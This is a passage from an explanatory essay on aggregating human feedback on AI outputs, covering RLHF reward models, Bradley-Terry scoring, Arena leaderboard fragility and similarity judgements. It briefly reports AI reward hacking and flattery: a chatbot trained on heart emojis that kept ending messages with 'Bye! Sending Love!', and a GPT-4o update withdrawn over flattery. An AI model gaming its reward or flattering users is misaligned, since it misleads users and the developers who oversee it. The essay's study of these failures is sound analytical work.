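# Combining Sparse Human Feedback on AI Outputs: Aggregation, Drift and Gaming

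## What human feedback on AI outputs is meant to measure

Developers train and compare AI systems partly using human feedback, which consists of people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers rely on it most where no program can check the output, as with the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply. Human attention is limited, so people see only a small share of the outputs and record little about each, often a single click. An aggregation rule is a procedure for combining many people's clicks into a score. The score stands in for a judgement that nobody has time to make on every output.

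A developer might want a question-answering model that is correct and says when it is unsure. The model produces millions of answers, but the developer can pay for three labels on each of only 1,000. For each answer, the developer wants to know whether it is true and whether its stated confidence fits the evidence. How much the developer can learn about this from the labels depends on what they ask the labelers to do.

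### What a label records

A preference label records that one of two outputs is better. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, developers favour these labels mainly because people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But the label omits the reason. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, as our developer would want, but the label doesn't show whether the rater rewarded the right name, the caveat or the length. Length is a plausible reason, because *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three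 collections of preference labels, including PRISM, and found that all three favoured more verbose answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a worse case among the common errors in such data, where people prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. A preference label also has no zero point, so the better of two false answers is still marked as preferred.

A rating scores one output by itself, say from 1 to 5, which supplies the zero point. But it can give the same score to outputs the evaluator wants to distinguish. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces an honesty scale that gives 1 to a confident, entirely wrong answer and 3 to both "I don't know" and a confident answer with minor errors. A model that declines hard questions could therefore earn the same average as one that answers them confidently but slightly wrong, even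 though our developer cares about the difference. Survey researchers compared ratings and rankings long before language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites their findings that the two formats capture overall preference about equally well but pick up different aspects of it, and that forced choices separate the options more sharply. Many developers combine the formats in a graded comparison. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces the rater to lean one way.

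Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback costs the developer almost nothing because ordinary users provide it, but they usually press neither button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart emoji. Users seldom reacted warmly to refusals, even proper ones, so a model trained to predict hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. An honest "I don't know" may well be penalised too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Meta's character-chat products skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of flattery.

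In a similarity judgement, a person says how alike two outputs are, or which of several is least like the others. These judgements can show that ten answers make the same claim in different words. They don't show which outputs are better, and answers that match may all be wrong. Unless the developer specifies which aspect to compare, one person will compare the wording and another the content.

### Two uses for the same labels

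Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a modest number of labels into a training signal for any output. The standard reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the procedure OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them.
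2. For each further prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference labels, so nine answers yield 36. All 36 come from one person at one sitting, and they are strongly correlated.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for an answer where it would otherwise predict the next word. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the gap between two scores to the odds of a choice.
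4. The main model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the main model towards whatever scored well.

Liu and colleagues write the goal of the last step as maximising

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a model free to move anywhere can exploit the places where the estimate is wrong.

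In step 4, a reward model trained on our developer's 3,000 labels would score the millions of outputs, with no human judging any of them. How well it can substitute for human judges depends partly on how much people agree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, nearly as well as another contractor would.

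The other use is to rank finished models. Raters compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which they prefer its answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Such rankings have since become a business, and Lambert notes that Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard based on these votes, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

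Noisy labels are a bigger problem for testing a reward model than for training one. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each of a set of reply pairs, then trained reward models on different versions of the labels. When they tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy barely changed, from 59.0% before training to between 58.9% and 60.2% after. When they tested on pairs where all three people had agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%, and using only unanimous labels for training made little difference. Unanimous pairs are presumably easier, however, and the people were judging how engaging a reply was. Nie and colleagues suggest that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Still, the results give a developer who can collect three labels per answer a reason to use them for the test set first.

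### Whose standard

Evaluator intent is the standard by which the evaluator would judge an output after full and careful inspection. The evaluator is whoever decides what counts as good and commissions the judgements, which here is the developer. The definition is deliberately hypothetical because the developer will never inspect most of the answers, so the score is an estimate of what such an inspection would find. Raters supply the judgements, and users ask the questions. One person can hold two of these roles, as when a user acts as a rater by pressing thumbs-up, but the roles come with different interests.

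Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that many parties influenced InstructGPT. Contractors chose between answers, researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Those customers had their own users, who might have wanted something different. When aims conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in collecting training labels but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. As a result, the reward model and the win rate measured somewhat different things.

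Evaluators usually instruct raters through written guidelines, which can work very well. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The group asked whether they personally found a post hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, the group given a short definition of hate speech and no further guidance agreed 72.5% of the time, and the group given detailed criteria agreed 93.7% of the time.

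No guideline covers everything, though, and guidelines can conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the room this leaves to raters "discretion". They point out that a choice between two answers doesn't by itself show which principle the rater put first. Our developer's guidelines, "be correct" and "say when you are unsure", conflict whenever both answers are right but one is blunt and the other hedged.

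### What a rater is for

How raters should use that room depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts. On the extension account, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, since OpenAI screened contractors partly by their agreement with its researchers. On the evidence account, raters supply independent evidence, either of a fact or of what some community believes, and designers would be irrational to ignore it. Coyne's example is Anthropic's 2022 work, which let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. On the authority account, raters act as a "mini-legislature" whose choices bind the designers because of who the raters are, whether or not the choices are correct.

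A hard case shows how the three differ. Suppose that, under the developer's guidelines, an answer that flags a conflict between sources is better than one that doesn't. One rater has thought about this and disagrees. She rates carefully and honestly, but she considers caveats padding and always picks the blunt answer. On one pair, her two colleagues choose the hedged answer and she chooses the blunt one.

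If raters are meant to apply the developer's judgement, the dissenting rater's label is a mistake. Majority vote discards it, and the hedged answer wins outright. If two of the three raters had shared her taste, the developer should have overruled the majority. Coyne would let the developer drop her from the pool if she kept diverging.

If raters are evidence of a fact, which of their judgments are relevant depends on the fact. If the fact is whether an answer is true, a rater's taste in caveats is irrelevant. A majority vote is again defensible, this time by Condorcet's jury theorem: when raters judge independently and are right more often than not, their majority is more reliable than any one of them. Votes cast on style don't meet that condition. This account therefore calls for a vote on truth alone, with most weight on raters who know the subject, and the developer may not set the result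 aside merely because they dislike it.

If raters are evidence of what the public prefers, her label counts as much as anyone's, and the result should be reported as a share, here two thirds for the hedged answer. Recording only that the hedged answer won would discard the share, which is what the developer set out to measure. But three raters are too few to estimate it well. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. If the raters were a fair sample of the public, the developer could pool all 1,000 answers to learn how people feel about caveats in general, but could not learn the split on any one answer.

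If raters have authority, each rater's judgment counts as a vote, and the developer may not discard it for departing from the guidelines. Coyne does not specify how to count the votes. Majority rule is the natural default, but giving a minority group's votes extra weight may be fairer, and only moral argument can settle which rule to use. The developer must also draw the raters at random or as a representative sample and agree to be bound by their votes, so three contractors who passed a screening test do not have this authority.

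Coyne advises against asking raters one question that mixes several standards. He recommends the evidence account for factual accuracy and the extension account for style, since the product is the designer's own. Our developer would then ask separately whether an answer is true and whether it expresses uncertainty as the guidelines require. The dissenting rater's taste would affect only the second question, where it counts as an error. This seems right, though it takes more of each rater's time, so the same budget covers fewer answers. The case is also easier than many real ones because this rater has a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer such questions without holding any opinion, and that developers should find out whether responses are preferences at all before combining them.

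### Five ways the score can part from intent

| What goes wrong | Who or what causes it | Would more labels cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Tired or hurried raters, whose slips lean in no particular direction | Largely yes, since the slips cancel out |
| Honest disagreement | Raters who hold different standards, or guidelines that leave room for them | No. More labels measure the split more exactly but do not settle it |
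| Drift | Raters whose labelling habits shift over time, or an evaluator whose own standard shifts | No. Old and new labels measure different things, and an average blends them |
| Dishonest reporting | A rater, or a coordinated group, who labels so as to move the result | Only if the added labels come from honest and independent people |
| Reward hacking | Optimisation, which steers the model to outputs that score well and that the evaluator did not want | Not more labels of the same kind, because they reward the same behaviour |

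Collecting more ratings on its own reduces only random error. If each rater gets one answer in five wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote of three raters is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 6%.

A taste that all the raters share, such as a liking for long or confident answers, doesn't fit neatly into the table. It belongs with honest disagreement, but the raters disagree with the evaluator rather than with each other, so their labels look clean. Extra labels make the score more precise without removing this bias, which optimisation can then exploit. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly to attract heart emojis, hearts rose by as much as 28% in a live test. When they pushed the same training too far, the model kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

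## From pairwise preferences to scores

A preference label compares two outputs, but a developer usually wants a score for every output. Converting labels into scores requires an assumption about how raters choose. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model and Arena's leaderboard are both based on it.

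### The formula and the fit

Suppose every output has a strength, which is a positive number, and a rater who compares A with B picks A with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If A has a strength of 4 and B a strength of 1, raters pick A 80% of the time, at odds of 4 to 1. An output's score, s, is the logarithm of its strength. In terms of scores, the assumption becomes

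P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%. Because predictions depend only on gaps, adding 5 to every score changes none of them, so whoever fits the model has to set one score by convention. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an earlier model, in which raters form a noisy impression of each output and pick the one that seems better. It uses the normal curve where Bradley and Terry use the logistic one, and the two models' predictions differ noticeably only for very lopsided pairs.

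Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per label:

log-likelihood = Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite result. When a 95% favourite wins, the scores barely change, but when it loses, they change 19 times as much.

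Training a reward model is the same problem. Liu and colleagues write the objective as maximising the average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer to prompt x and y_l is the other one. Training minimises the negative of this average, which is the loss. A label contributes 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points below.

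A leaderboard fits a separate score for each model, so a model without votes has no score. A reward model instead calculates scores from the text, so a label on one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers that no rater has seen. In a simple case from Liu and colleagues, the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and answer, so training is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features.

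### Scores for pairs nobody compared

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B to C in 6 of 10. The fit reproduces both shares exactly. The odds of A against B are 8 to 2, or 4, so A's score is log 4 ≈ 1.39 above B's. The odds of B against C are 6 to 4, or 1.5, so B's score is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 above C's. That puts A 1.79 above C. Adding score gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds of A against C are 4 × 1.5 = 6, and A should beat C about 86% of the time, though no rater has compared them.

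That 86% is very uncertain. The variance of a gap estimated from n direct comparisons is roughly 1 / (n·p·(1 − p)), where p is the share that one side won. This gives 0.63 for A against B and 0.42 for B against C. Variances add along a chain, so the gap between A and C has a variance of 1.04. The 95% interval for A's chance of beating C runs from about 45% to 98%, so C could even be slightly better. With 100 comparisons on each link and the same shares, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 92%.

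When two outputs are compared through a chain of other outputs, each extra link adds error to the estimated difference between them, though additional routes between the two reduce it. A large dataset can therefore still compare some outputs poorly if few votes connect them. Suppose two groups of models have 10,000 votes within each group but only ten between the groups. The order inside each group may be clear, but an even split of those ten votes is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%.

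The scores of two outputs can't be compared if no chain of comparisons links them. Suppose D beats E in 7 of 10 comparisons and nobody compares either of them with A, B or C. Adding 100 to the scores of both D and E leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so the data can't show whether D is better than A. For all the scores to be comparable, the comparisons must form a connected graph, meaning that if you draw a dot for each output and a line between any two that raters compared, there is a path between every pair of dots.

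Even with a connected graph, one-sided results can make finite scores impossible. If A had beaten B ten times out of ten, widening the gap between their scores would always make the labels more probable, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the outputs into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Small samples often don't meet this condition. A common remedy is to add a small penalty on large scores.

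Reward models have a similar problem, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. No label links an answer about South African politics with an answer about tax law, and adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss. Only the network's shared weights relate scores across prompts, and the labels provide no check on how well they do so. Our developer can therefore trust the reward model more when it ranks two answers to the same question than when it scores the answer to one question above the answer to another.

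### How Arena builds a ranking

Arena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

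*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on some 50 models by January 2024. In June 2026, Angelopoulos put the total at more than 82 million votes, with over 10 million visitors a month, in *$100M in eight months*. That total includes votes on image and video generators, which the platform also ranks, so no single ranking uses all of it.

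According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena filters out duplicate votes, votes on answers that give away a model's identity and votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It then weights the remaining votes when fitting the Bradley-Terry model, because it does not draw all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on closely matched models, where the order is hardest to establish, and divided each vote's weight by the chance of drawing that pair. If the site draws one pair twice as often as another, each of that pair's votes counts half as much. Without this correction, the choice of pairs could influence the scores whenever the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes imperfectly.

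Arena's rules also keep the graph connected. Developers can test unreleased variants under code names and choose which one to release. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, so unreleased models cannot form a group disconnected from the public ones. At least 20% of battles are between public models only. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Against well-measured opponents of similar strength, that many votes would be enough to estimate its win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

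Comparisons between models from different periods are less reliable. Arena retires older models, for instance when a newer one in the same series arrives. Two models that were never on the site together can be compared only through a chain of other models, and the error grows along that chain as it did from A to C.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula gives each model one score meant to hold in every setting, but Arena's changelog records cases where votes depended on the setting. In August 2025 Arena noticed that the style of a response affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it stopped adjusting the search ranking for style while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it began to count votes from battles that it had inserted into conversations with a single model. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they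 came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the formula. If equally good models win 55% of the time when they appear on the left, appearing there multiplies their odds of winning by 55/45. The fit can estimate this effect separately, at about 0.2 on the score scale, and keep it out of the models' scores. This corrects only for biases that somebody has noticed and recorded.

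The model also assumes that all raters belong to one population. Suppose half the raters are programmers who pick A over B nine times in ten, and the other half pick A one time in ten. Together they split 50–50, so the model gives A and B equal scores, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

Votes are also supposed to be independent. The 36 labels from a single InstructGPT ranking were not independent, and neither are repeated votes by one Arena visitor who always prefers the longer answer. If 100 people each cast ten identical votes, a calculation that treats them as 1,000 separate opinions gives a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be. People who cast fraudulent or coordinated votes violate the assumption deliberately.

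Finally, the model requires transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must tend to beat C. A sensible rater can violate this. For example, a rater might like detail but reject an answer three times as long as the alternative. She would prefer a 200-word answer to a 100-word one and a 300-word answer to the 200-word one, but the 100-word answer to the 300-word one. If she compares each pair ten times and always makes the same choice, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in each pair.

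Milder inconsistencies also distort the scores, because the formula also requires the odds to multiply. If raters in the earlier example then compare A with C ten times and split 5–5, no three scores can reproduce all the results. The best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 67% of the time, although raters chose A 80% of the time. They also place C slightly above B, even though B won six of its ten comparisons with C.

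Chiang and colleagues point out that the method remains usable when its assumptions fail. With enough votes, the fitted scores converge to the best approximation of the win rates, and a corrected error formula gives valid intervals around them. But the scores can fit well overall and still be wrong about a particular pair, as they are about B and C here, so a developer choosing between two models should also look at their direct results if there are enough of them.

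### Two votes out of 57,477

Even if every assumption held, the top place could depend on very few votes. Researchers at MIT and IBM Research set out to measure how few. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

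1. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. Following Arena's practice, they counted a decisive vote as two matches with the same result and a tie as one win and one loss.
2. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the leader and a close rival.
3. They deleted the votes that helped the leader most and fitted the model again to check whether the order had really changed.

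The last step confirms every reversal they report, but the shortcut can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower than their figures. They used datasets that Arena had released, rather than the live leaderboard. They also used MT-bench, a set of test questions with its own votes, and some sports results for comparison.

| Data | Who judged | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
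| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |

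In the Chatbot Arena data, two preview versions of GPT-4 swapped places after two votes were deleted. Each vote recorded a loss by one of them to a much weaker model. Vicuna-13b had won on a question about packaging Python code, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Upsets like these have the most influence on the fitted scores. When Huang and colleagues gave the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged the GPT-4 answer more useful both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that a voter may misclick or not pay attention. The voters may also have had reasons that GPT-5.1's judgments didn't reflect.

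The result is less strange than it looks, because a narrow lead can depend on a few votes. If two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,001 times, deleting three of its wins puts the other ahead. That is a reason to call the models tied, but not to think the voting has gone badly wrong. If one model had won 9,000 times, it would take 8,001 deletions. Comparing the deletions with all 57,477 votes also makes the finding look more extreme than it is, since with at least 45 models, most of those votes presumably involved neither of the top two.

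Random deletion does much less damage. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader kept first place in 77 of them. In every other dataset, the leader kept first place in all the trials. Still, the Arena leader's position is not secure if it loses first place in nearly a quarter of such trials. Separating close models takes many votes. If one model wins 51% of its direct comparisons with another, it takes about 9,600 comparisons for a 95% interval to exclude a tie.

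The study provides much less evidence about the rest of the ranking. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten, but in both cases the models that swapped were neighbours on either side of the cut-off. Huang and colleagues did not show that a few deletions could lift a model from fortieth place to the top. They also confirmed that the size of the gap between models matters. After they removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63, which is still only about 0.1% of the votes, so the fragility extended beyond one unusually close pair.

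Confidence intervals are a partial remedy. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, running from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. In the sample ranking in *Arena-Rank*, published when Arena was called LMArena, OpenAI's o3 was fourth with a score of 1,079, but under Arena's rule its spread would run from second place to at least ninth. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124, and its interval did not overlap with those of the other nine models listed. However, the intervals only account for random sampling, so a ranking based on them can still depend on a few unusual votes. When Huang and colleagues ranked the Chatbot Arena models by their intervals, deleting 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

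Huang and colleagues think MT-bench held up better because of its questions and its raters. Its designers wrote its 80 multi-turn questions to separate models on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Arena uses whatever prompts its visitors type, many of which may not distinguish good models from each other. This explanation is plausible, but MT-bench also included only six models, which may have been further apart, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Expert raters are unlikely to be the main cause, because when a judge model replaced them, changing the leader on MT-bench still took 1.67% of the votes, several hundred times the share needed with Arena's visitors.

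## Similarity judgements

The Bradley-Terry model places outputs on a single line from worse to better. Similarity judgements record only which outputs belong together, so they can't replace preference labels, but they can capture differences that a single score leaves out. For example, raters might like a blunt answer and a heavily hedged one equally well, so the two would get similar scores despite having little in common.

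### Asking people what is alike

In the simplest format, a rater sees two outputs and scores their similarity, say from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (identical). This works only if raters use the scale in the same way. Suppose one rater scores the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C as 6, 5 and 4, and another scores them 3, 2 and 1. They rank the pairs identically, but if the first had scored only B–C and the second only A–B, B–C would look like the closer pair, by 4 to 3. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, point out the further assumption that people can put a number on the similarity they perceive.

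The triplet task avoids both problems. A rater sees three outputs and picks the odd one out, which amounts to picking the closest pair. Both raters above would pick C. Each choice compares three similarities in one person's head at one moment, so it doesn't matter whether that person is generous or strict with numbers. However, a choice doesn't record how close the chosen pair is. The odd one out is obvious in "cat, dog, candelabra" but not in "knife, table, candelabra", yet a single rater's click looks the same for both. Triplets are also numerous, with about 166 million in our developer's 1,000 answers.

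Asking which of two separate pairs is more alike also needs no shared scale, but people may find the question hard to answer. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people 25 such questions each, using randomly paired words and images. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed 52.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that several readings of a comparison can be reasonable, but it could also mean that many random comparisons had no meaningful answer. The 52.8% figure probably comes mostly from questions that mixed words with images, since the other kinds averaged more than nine judgements per comparison.

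### The odd-one-out model

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, used triplets to map 1,854 everyday objects from a collection called THINGS. Online workers saw three photographs at a time, without captions, and picked the odd one out. The researchers then modelled these choices.

1. Each object i gets a vector x_i, which is a list of numbers, none of them negative. Each number stands for the degree to which the object has some property. Nobody names the properties in advance.
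2. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their vectors. To calculate it, multiply the two objects' numbers for each property and add up the results: S_ij = Σ x_if · x_jf, where f runs over the properties.
3. A softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that a rater picks i and j as the closest pair is

   exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

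4. Training adjusts the vectors to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty on the total size of the numbers pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose objects have only two properties, being food and being red, and a tomato has the vector (1, 1), milk (2, 0) and lipstick (0, 1). The similarity of tomato and milk is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2, that of tomato and lipstick is 1, and that of milk and lipstick is 0. The exponentials of these similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the model predicts that raters will pair tomato with milk 67% of the time, tomato with lipstick 24% and milk with lipstick 9%. If a colourless, inedible object with the vector (0, 0) replaces the lipstick, the figure for tomato and milk rises to 79%. Their similarity is unchanged, but the tomato is less similar to the new object than it was to the lipstick. With only two pairs to choose between, the formula would be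 the Bradley-Terry model with similarities in place of scores.

The first release of the data contained 1,450,119 triplets, roughly 0.13% of the 1.06 billion possible. This small share can be enough because the model estimates each object's properties rather than each triplet separately. After fitting, 49 properties remained, giving the model about 91,000 learned numbers, or one for every 16 triplets. Many of the properties were easy to interpret as categories, uses or visual features. To check that the model also worked for comparisons nobody had made, Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects, removed every triplet that contained two or more of them, and refitted the model. Its similarities for pairs of those objects correlated at 0.90 with similarities from new human choices.

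No model can predict every choice, because people don't all choose alike. Zheng and colleagues collected up to 25 answers to each of 1,000 further triplets. On the triplets that kept at least 20 answers after quality checks, the best possible model would always predict the most common answer and be right 67.3% of the time. Their model was right 63.7% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so the model achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. The true ceiling may be slightly lower, because chance inflates the most common answer's share in such a small sample.

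This ceiling of about 67% combines two sources of disagreement that an evaluator would treat differently. One rater may answer the same triplet differently on another day, and two raters may consistently care about different properties. The workers also had no instructions about which properties should count. Detailed criteria sharply raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment and might do the same here, but the judgements would then reflect the evaluator's idea of similarity more than the workers' own.

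### Reshaping what a vision model treats as similar

A vision model also turns each image into a vector, so researchers can calculate its odd one out for any triplet and compare it with people's. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for a wide range of models. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, had almost no correlation with its agreement with people (r = 0.10), and models with more parameters did no better. The training data and the training objective mattered much more. The researchers then used people's THINGS choices to learn a linear transformation, a matrix that stretches and rotates each model's vectors. This improved agreement with those choices and with two datasets that other researchers had collected by asking people to arrange images on a screen, so the improvement wasn't specific to the triplet task.

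Fitting a model to people's choices can make it worse at other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used a later release of THINGS with 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. For one version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, a transformation fitted only to these choices raised agreement with them from 46.7% to 60.1%. But when the model learned new categories from five examples each, the transformation reduced its average accuracy from 67.7% to 47.6%.

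The questions cause this problem because three random objects usually have little in common, so people sort them by broad categories such as animals and tools. A transformation fitted only to those choices need not keep a tabby cat apart from other cats. In a test on CLIP, only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour after such a transformation. Muttenthaler and colleagues added a second term to the training objective that penalises changes to the relations between nearby images. With this term, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour, agreement with people stayed at about 60%, and accuracy on new categories rose to 69.9%, slightly above where it had started. Models trained only on ImageNet did not benefit consistently. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those models had never learned the concepts people use to sort objects, in which case rearranging their vectors would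 not help.

Later researchers fine-tuned the models themselves on human similarity data. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a different set of human choices, before and after such fine-tuning. The models' agreement with those choices rose from 39–54% to 57–58%.

### Learning what matters before learning what is better

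A reward model trained on preference labels has to learn both which features of an output matter and how much each one matters. With few labels, it can easily mistake a feature that only happened to accompany the preferred outputs for one that matters. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two tasks. Its example is a robot carrying a mug of coffee. The robot's owner wants the mug near the table on some days, in case it falls, and far from it on others, but the distance from the table matters in both cases.

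In SIRL, a person watches three movements of the robot and picks the two most alike. A neural network learns to turn each movement into a vector, so that the two chosen movements lie closer to each other than to the third. For a chosen pair P1 and P2 and a rejected movement N, the loss is

max(d(P1, P2) − d(P1, N) + α, 0)

plus the same expression with P1 and P2 exchanged. Here d is the squared distance between two vectors, and α is a margin. The loss is zero once the rejected movement is further away than the chosen one by at least α. The researchers then freeze this network and train a small reward model on top of it with ordinary preference labels and the Bradley-Terry formula.

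They tested this with simulated people in a small grid world and on a simulated robot arm. Each arm movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, but only four features, such as the distance to a laptop, affected the simulated person's choices. With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL predicted preferences better than every alternative, including networks given 1,000 preference queries instead. With only 100 queries on the robot arm, it did no better than a network with random weights. Networks pre-trained on preferences often did worse than random ones, which fits the worry about accidental correlations.

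A study with ten human participants gave weaker support. Each answered 100 similarity queries and 100 preference queries about the simulated arm, this time with two features. The shared representation was about twice as good as a random one at recovering those features. It also improved predictions of preferences, even for people whose similarity answers were not used in training, but by much less than in the simulations. Bobu and colleagues had told participants which two features to consider, and they acknowledge that this "almost 'engineered'" their idea of similarity.

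Bobu and colleagues do not give a single figure for the labels saved, and any saving depends on reusing the similarity judgements. For one person with one task, 1,000 similarity queries add a lot of work, since the simulations used at most 190 preference queries to learn each reward. If a hundred tasks share the same features, that is ten similarity queries per task. A developer of language models might collect similarity judgements once and then learn the tastes of many groups of users from a few preferences each. But the experiments covered only robot movements, and two prose answers can differ in far more than four ways.

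### Checking an automatic similarity judge

Evaluators also use similarity judgements to count matches. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. Human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals gave them 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare. They defined two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. If one reviewer wants error bars on a chart and another dislikes its colours, the two criticisms count as different.

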